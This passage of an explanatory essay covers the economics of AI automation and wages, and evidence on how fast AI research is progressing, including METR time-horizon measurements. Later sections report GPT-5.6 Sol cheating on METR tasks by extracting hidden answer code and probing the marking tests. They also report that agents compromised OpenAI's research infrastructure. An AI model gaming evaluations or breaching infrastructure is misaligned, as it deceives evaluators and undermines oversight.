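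Under the formula, that can happen quickly. The limit is 10 times at s = 0.9 and 100 times at s = 0.99, and it grows without bound as s approaches 1. s can also rise within the same job. An engineer is safe with s at a third, but an agent that also tested the code, maintained it and discussed requirements with customers would raise s a great deal.

### Quality in linked tasks

In some jobs, one bad step can spoil everything else. The economist Michael Kremer described this in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Alex Imas gives everyday examples in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, including a cook who follows only most of a recipe and a drummer who is on the beat only most of the time.

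Suppose a job has ten steps, a person gets each one right 90% of the time, and the result is worthless unless all ten are right. The chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If AI takes over nine of the steps and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. The person's remaining step also matters more, because improving it from 90% to 95% now adds nearly five percentage points to the chance of success, compared with about two before.

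When AI takes over some tasks, a worker with fixed hours can spend more time on the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) call this the "focus" mechanism in *O-Ring Automation*. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents, for instance, can give more thought to strategy. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, labour income can rise under partial automation. They also conclude that exposure measures overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because these measures add up the risk to each task separately. Two occupations with the same average exposure could fare differently if AI could do the critical step in only one of them.

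The same multiplication can work against the worker later. If AI reaches 99% on the tenth step too, a fully automated job succeeds 90% of the time, while one with a person at 95% on that step succeeds 87% of the time. The firm would then get better results without the person, even before counting the wage. As machines improve at the other nine steps, a human mistake is also more likely to spoil a job that would otherwise have succeeded.

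Automating one step changes the return to automating the next, so Gans and Goldfarb expect firms sometimes to adopt several tools at once, even if AI quality improves smoothly. A worker's labour could therefore rise in value for years before the firm suddenly reorganises.

### Growing demand

In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone ends up doing the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it. Much depends on how many more customers are attracted if automation lowers the price.

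As a simple case, suppose that labour is the only cost, AI is free, and competition makes firms pass every saving on to customers. Automating a share s of the work then cuts the price to 1 − s times its original level. The elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If e stays constant, sales grow by a factor of (1 − s)^(−e). Each sale needs only 1 − s times as much labour as before, so employment changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(1 − e). With 90% of the work automated, employment stays the same if e = 1, roughly triples if e = 1.5, and falls by about two-thirds if e = 0.5.

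Narayanan gives several examples of strong demand. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, which needed tellers. Successive programming tools each made software developers almost ten times as productive, yet the number of software engineers grew by a factor of roughly 10,000. He also cites radiologists, whose numbers have grown despite a famous prediction that they would nearly disappear. He includes translators because there is practically no limit to how much people could translate.

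In these cases, the extra output still needed some human work. If an AI could handle a new client from start to finish, cheaper legal advice might bring in ten times as many clients without creating work for any more lawyers. Demand can keep people employed only while part of the work still requires them.

Employment and wages can also move in opposite directions, so growth in an occupation doesn't prove that its workers are doing well. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effect depends on whether automation removes the more or less expert parts of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages may rise as employment falls. If it takes over the hardest part, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise as wages fall.

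### Work that people want a person to do

Some tasks may stay with humans because customers care who does them. Susskind gives chess as an example. Computers have been stronger than the world champion for decades, yet in late 2022 the game was more popular than at any time since 1972. People enjoy seeing what a human mind can achieve. They may also want a hand-tailored suit, or someone who can feel their suffering to sit with them at the end of their life. For some tasks the reason is moral. People may think a human should pass a prison sentence, even if a machine would judge more accurately.

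Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that many such preferences would survive a large enough quality gap. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that knows them perfectly, never tires and matches the best therapists in the world. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child a much better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Susskind agrees that few people would keep preferring a human doctor no matter how good the machine became. In his view, many claims about empathy confuse how people used to get a service with what they wanted from it. For example, people who once liked their accountant now file their taxes online.

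Restrepo's argument is harder to apply to sport. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that human struggle is part of what spectators pay for, so no amount of computing could replace the athletes. They also note that people spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If they still wanted humans to provide these services, demand for human work could grow along with the economy.

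Where customers prefer human workers, the number of jobs matters as much as the preference itself. Millions of people can watch the same few chess players, so a strong preference for human players creates few jobs. Nursing and teaching could employ far more people, but their customers also care about the result and might choose a machine that did the work better.

### Models in which wages collapse

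In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh build a model in which wages can rise or collapse. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are complements, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the point at which machines can do every task.

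In one of their examples, there is enough machinery to do ten times the work of the whole labour force, but only on tasks that machines can handle. Their equations give the following figures, where output and wages both equal 1 when machines can't do any of the tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
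| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise nearly sevenfold while people are the bottleneck, then fall by about 85% as machines' share of the tasks rises from 83% to 91%. There are still tasks that only people can do, but there are now too many people for those tasks, so some have to compete with machines for the others.

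The table holds the amount of machinery fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, and more machinery makes the remaining human work scarcer. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Labour stays scarce only while the ratio of machinery to workers is above F/(1 − F), where F is the share of tasks machines can do. That threshold is 9 when machines can do 90% of tasks, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Each time the human share halves, the economy needs roughly twice as much machinery per worker to keep labour scarce.

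Their four scenarios differ mainly in how complex human tasks can get. In the first, there is no upper limit, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages then rise forever, at about the pace of the past century. In two others, machines reach a limit after either 20 years or five. Output grows up to ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that in the 20-year case wages collapse before full automation. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover after investment catches up.

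Korinek and Suh also answer the common argument that technology always creates new jobs. They say a new job usually combines old tasks in a new way. A prompt engineer decides on a goal, writes something, reads the reply and judges whether to try again, and people did all of this before chatbots existed. If machines can already do each of these tasks, they may be able to do the new job as soon as it appears. This argument depends on the assumption that work breaks down into a fixed set of small tasks, and a machine might be able to do each task separately but still fail to combine them.

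According to the paper, wages could still keep growing after AGI if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. These "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce.

### Growth without workers

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, asks what happens in the long run if computing power keeps growing without limit and some finite amount of it can do any kind of work, including physical work done through machines. He distinguishes bottleneck work (perhaps energy production and science), which the economy cannot keep growing without, from supplementary work (perhaps crafts and hospitality), which it can.

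He concludes that machines will eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage, because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing. If only people produced energy, for example, there would soon be far too little of it for everything else the machines could make. It would then be worth using some computing power to produce energy too.

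Once that happens, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Restrepo writes the wage as W = A × CEU, where CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to reproduce the person's work and A is the output that one unit of computing power can produce. In the earlier example, the consultant's CEU was a tenth of an AI hour. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than this formula gives, because otherwise firms would automate it.

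Total wages stop growing while computing power and output keep growing, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result from a model in which data drives automation. If automation is eventually complete, people's share of tasks declines only slowly in the long run, yet growth is explosive and wages stagnate.

Labour's share of income might take a long time to disappear. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would together have about 10^26 to 10^28, so total computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of roughly 80,000 to 8 million to match them. This comparison probably overstates how long that share would last, because a machine may need less computing than a brain to do the same work. Korinek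 and Suh give the example of a sum that takes a computer one operation but may take a brain the equivalent of billions.

Restrepo still thinks that workers as a group would earn more than before AI. If they didn't, some of them could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources. For example, a farmer can't go back to his old way of farming if a data centre has outbid him for the field.

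Restrepo's comparison is also with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's table, wages after the collapse are likewise no lower than with no automation, but they are far below their peak. People today are somewhere in between. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does, and add that the owners of AI might use their wealth to gain political power and pay workers less than their work is worth.

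How wages change during the transition depends on what limits AI. If computing power is the scarce resource, Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly, though particular groups would lose income for a time as AI took over some of their tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, changes come suddenly. People whose work AI can't yet do might earn large premiums, then lose them once AI can do all their tasks.

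Thompson and colleagues think the wait could be long. They cite an estimate that human workers would remain cheaper for decades at some computer vision tasks (interpreting images) that machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also warn that computing power may not keep growing as it has, since yearly performance gains in ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018.

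### The assumption that divides the two sides

The optimistic and pessimistic models make mostly the same predictions about what happens while people remain a bottleneck. They differ on whether there will always be some work that growth depends on and that machines can't do at any finite cost. Restrepo assumes there won't be. If he is wrong about even one kind of bottleneck work, the value of that work would have to keep rising for as long as the economy kept growing, and so would the pay of the people who did it.

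That one exception might not help everybody. If only a few thousand people had the necessary skill, they would become very rich while others competed with machines. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in their model, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, and automation devalues the work of most others. For wages in general to hold up, the remaining human work also has to be plentiful or rise in value fast enough to make up for there being less of it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) states that, in its own model, labour income collapses if and only if the share of tasks that need people shrinks faster than the value of what remains rises.

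The argument that some work will always need people is weakest where customers care only about the result. Korinek and Suh consider a limit on the complexity of human tasks because the human brain is a physical system with limited computing ability. Nobody has identified a kind of purely cognitive work that a machine could never do. The argument is stronger where customers are paying partly for a person's involvement, or where the law requires it. Whether such work could employ most people depends on tastes and political choices that are very hard to predict.

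Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that reorganising firms to use AI will take decades even if Restrepo is right about where the economy ends up, and wages might rise for much of that time. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are highest when machines can do about 82% of tasks, just before they start to fall, so several good years for workers would be consistent with either outcome.

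## The case that progress will stay fast or accelerate

If wages hold up only until machines take over the last human tasks, the pace of AI progress determines how long that will be. People who expect the pace to hold or increase argue that AI has kept improving even as developers changed their methods, and that AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Better AI therefore adds research effort, which could offset the growing effort each improvement requires. They also argue that the same research is trying to give machines the abilities in which people still lead, such as research judgement. Much of the disagreement is about how much improvement the added research effort would produce, which nobody has measured well.

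### Progress through changes of method

Time horizons grew faster after developers turned to reasoning models in 2024. That could reflect the labs' focus on coding, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast early that year.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted. However, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved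 three between them.

Past progress doesn't guarantee that another new method will arrive in time, but AI's own contribution to research might make that more likely.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of their own.

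Those figures count activity. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work, is harder to measure, and the estimates conflict.

| Evidence | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR experiment, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 (tasks took 19% longer) |
| METR experiment, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 1.2 (18% less time) |
| METR experiment, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04 (4% less time) |
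| METR survey, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | 4 |

In the experiments, METR (2026) let developers choose their own tasks and then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The later results are statistically compatible with AI having no effect, but METR thinks they understate how much AI speeds up work. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

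Self-reports, by contrast, probably overstate AI's effect. Developers in the first experiment overestimated how much AI changed their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) therefore asked survey respondents separately about their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

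The Anthropic poll also covered a newer, stronger model than those in the experiments, so some of the gap may be real progress. METR argued in July 2026 that the eightfold increase in code made an uplift above 2x plausible for Anthropic's researchers. A reasonable guess for coding at the leading labs in mid-2026 seems to be about 2x, but 1.3x and 3x are also consistent with the evidence.

Coding is also only part of research. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

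### The feedback condition

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. If better software lets each chip do twice as much useful work, research effort doubles. But ideas get harder to find, partly because researchers can use each one only once. For example, they can't remove duplicated text from their training data a second time.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. After one doubling of research, the machines doing the research work 2^r times as fast. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates without any more hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

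With r at 1.5, doublings would take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6. Under the equations, infinitely many doublings would occur within about three and a half years. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the equations would have to stop the acceleration.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r at 1.07 and compares this with earlier estimates. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each estimate.

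| What the estimate covers | r | Range | Next doubling, if the last took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11.4 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 6.5 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 10 months |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 10.4 months |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13.5 months |

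Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes a slowdown.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from holding research back. From METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. On that basis AI comfortably meets the second condition, though here too the range includes failure. He also generously assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon.

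Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that the data are too weak to read this as a probability. Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove nearly half of the model's uncertainty.

A separate calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that such acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. The index has recently gained about 15 points a year, so research productivity would grow 3.6-fold in a year at 9% a point, and eightfold at 15%. The 9%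 estimate is based on the productivity gains that engineers report. If engineers overestimate those gains, as METR's participants did, the feedback is even weaker.

Progress could stay fast even if the condition isn't met, because the condition is for acceleration without more hardware or researchers, and the labs are adding both. Weaker feedback would still offset some of the increasing effort that each improvement takes.

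Even strong feedback might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computation to zero would double overall efficiency, and the gains would then stop. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms. AI could then become superhuman at improving its own software without getting much better at most jobs, at least for a time.

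### Scarce experiments and research taste

The main objection to the feedback argument is that researchers have to test their ideas, which often means training a model on scarce chips. Even a million AI researchers could be left waiting for the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with experiments using the rest. Tadepalli's model leaves out this constraint, so progress could stall for lack of experiments even if r is above 1. One attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

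The best reply is that a better researcher learns more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. A model that matched the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours would score 2, and using it in place of the expert would be like doubling the chip's speed.

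Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

Research taste was supposed to be one of the last human advantages, so this is probably the strongest recent evidence for fast progress. But the quality of the models' final results, as opposed to how quickly they matched the expert, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The problems were also small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. The best human experts first checked how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller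 improvement, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure that variation.

Neither the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' submissions contained a truly new component, so the test provides little evidence about whether people are more original. It also doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

Anthropic tested models' judgement in real work on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It gave the models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, shown how each session had ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

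In another trial, Anthropic's agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents achieved 97% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### A simple model of when AI takes over coding

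In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a calculation that anyone can rerun to estimate when an earlier milestone will arrive. That milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

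The model starts from coding uplift and subtracts 1, which leaves only the gain from AI. It then assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months until Automated Coder = D × log2((T − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, T is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, set u at 2, T at 20 and D at 5. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

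| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Starting uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Starting uplift of 1.2 and doubling time of 10 months | 6.6 | 66 | February 2032 |

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time and barely on the threshold, but there is little evidence for the doubling time. Two surveys of Anthropic staff put uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. The gain therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to three and a half months because the model in the second survey was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly in deference to colleagues. The first survey reported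 a median for 30 heavy users and the second a geometric mean, so some of the increase may come from the change in method.

METR's survey allows a rough check. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. This implies that the gain above 1 doubles about every seven months, which moves Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder to January 2029. They expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027, which would mean a doubling time of about 20 months and an Automated Coder in late 2033. Both the survey figures and Anthropic's are recollections and guesses.

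The project also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat encouraging. But the three methods are less independent than they look, because the same people guessed the inputs for all of them and say they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His co-author Eli Lifland expects later dates than the model gives, because the model may have unnoticed limitations.

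Faster improvement in research taste could move later milestones just as far. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the project's full model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes taste in large-scale research improves as fast as it did on their eight problems.

### How AI 2027 has held up

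In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace it had predicted. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

That is a good result for such a specific forecast, though the authors graded themselves and left out some of the older predictions. They wrongly expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Research uplift was also much further behind schedule than most other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. This is more serious than the error about China because the predicted acceleration depends on uplift.

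The project's current dates all assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without obstacles such as government intervention. But safety problems have already interrupted it. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the restriction mostly redirected research. Longer or broader restrictions would mean later dates than the project gives.

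### A pilot survey on acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people selected for their track record of accurate forecasts) whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace. Progress here means growth in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with the computing power saved by better methods.

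| Assumption | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects brought the two groups' estimates much closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised theirs. Better results on day-long research tasks would have changed their estimates little, as many already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters still doubted it. So few people took part that a handful of different answers could change any of these medians, and everyone answered before the evidence of 2026.

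The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Both estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects.

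## Whether progress has slowed so far

Predictions of a slowdown and of an acceleration both start from the recent pace of progress, which several groups have tried to measure. By December 2026 they had found no slowdown in programming or mathematics. But the measurements have become less precise as models have improved, and there is far less data on work that a computer can't check.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

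METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

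P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

In Kwa and colleagues' original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a b of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour, and extending the curve gives a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The 99% figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it gives some idea of how short a task might have to be for the result to need no checking.

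At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could safely hand over the tasks GPT-5 always completed if it knew in advance which ones they were.

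### From seven months to about four

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, close to the original estimate. It was shorter in recent years, at 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023.

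Part of that difference came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall, but says the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are used.

By March the estimates had moved again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The table combines this estimate with METR's revised figures.

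| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that the old seven-month trend would have put the best model's time horizon at a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Faisal reported a horizon of a working week for November, about twice that length. He also reported that horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The February and November figures imply slower growth, with a doubling every five months, but the February model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so the two figures can't settle whether the pace changed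 during the year.

Two outside analyses have tested the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and correcting them could also change the doubling time.

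Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up around 2024 may be an effect of the scale. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because every horizon in the table from o3 onwards is above 30 minutes.

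### Too few long tasks, and cheating

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model fails. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If a model completes nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and one or two results can move that point a long way. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

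Cheating has made progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark the work. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

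| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

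The June figure of 11.3 hours probably understates what the model could do, so it may not show a slowdown even though it is no better than February's 12 hours. METR's usual rule treats a model that cheats on a task as unable to do it, and the model may have been able to do some of those tasks. The rule makes sense for an employer, since a faked result is worthless. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues used longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help with the shortage of long tasks.

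### The expenditure horizon

In July METR (2026) proposed a measure based on money. Suppose a lab wants to make a piece of software faster and can spend its budget on either human researchers or AI agents. Agents usually make quick progress at first and then stop finding improvements, while people progress more steadily. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, and agents are the better value only below it.

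METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only some of the apples. It gathers those cheaply, but doubling the spending does not double the harvest. Once agents can reach every apple that people can, the two curves may never cross and the measure stops working. By many definitions, AI would then have automated this sort of research.

The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave AI agents a budget of more than $10,000. Human researchers would be expected to achieve an improvement of about 4% with that much money.

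The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The total human effort on the contest was worth an estimated $250,000, so agents working alone contributed very little.

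This result counts against the view that AI could already replace researchers, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown, since the newer models did better than the older ones. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. It also says its set-up wasted money, as experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though a cheaper set-up would probably not have raised the best speed-up. The test didn't measure people working with AI, who might do better than people or AI alone.

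### Straight lines and accelerating curves

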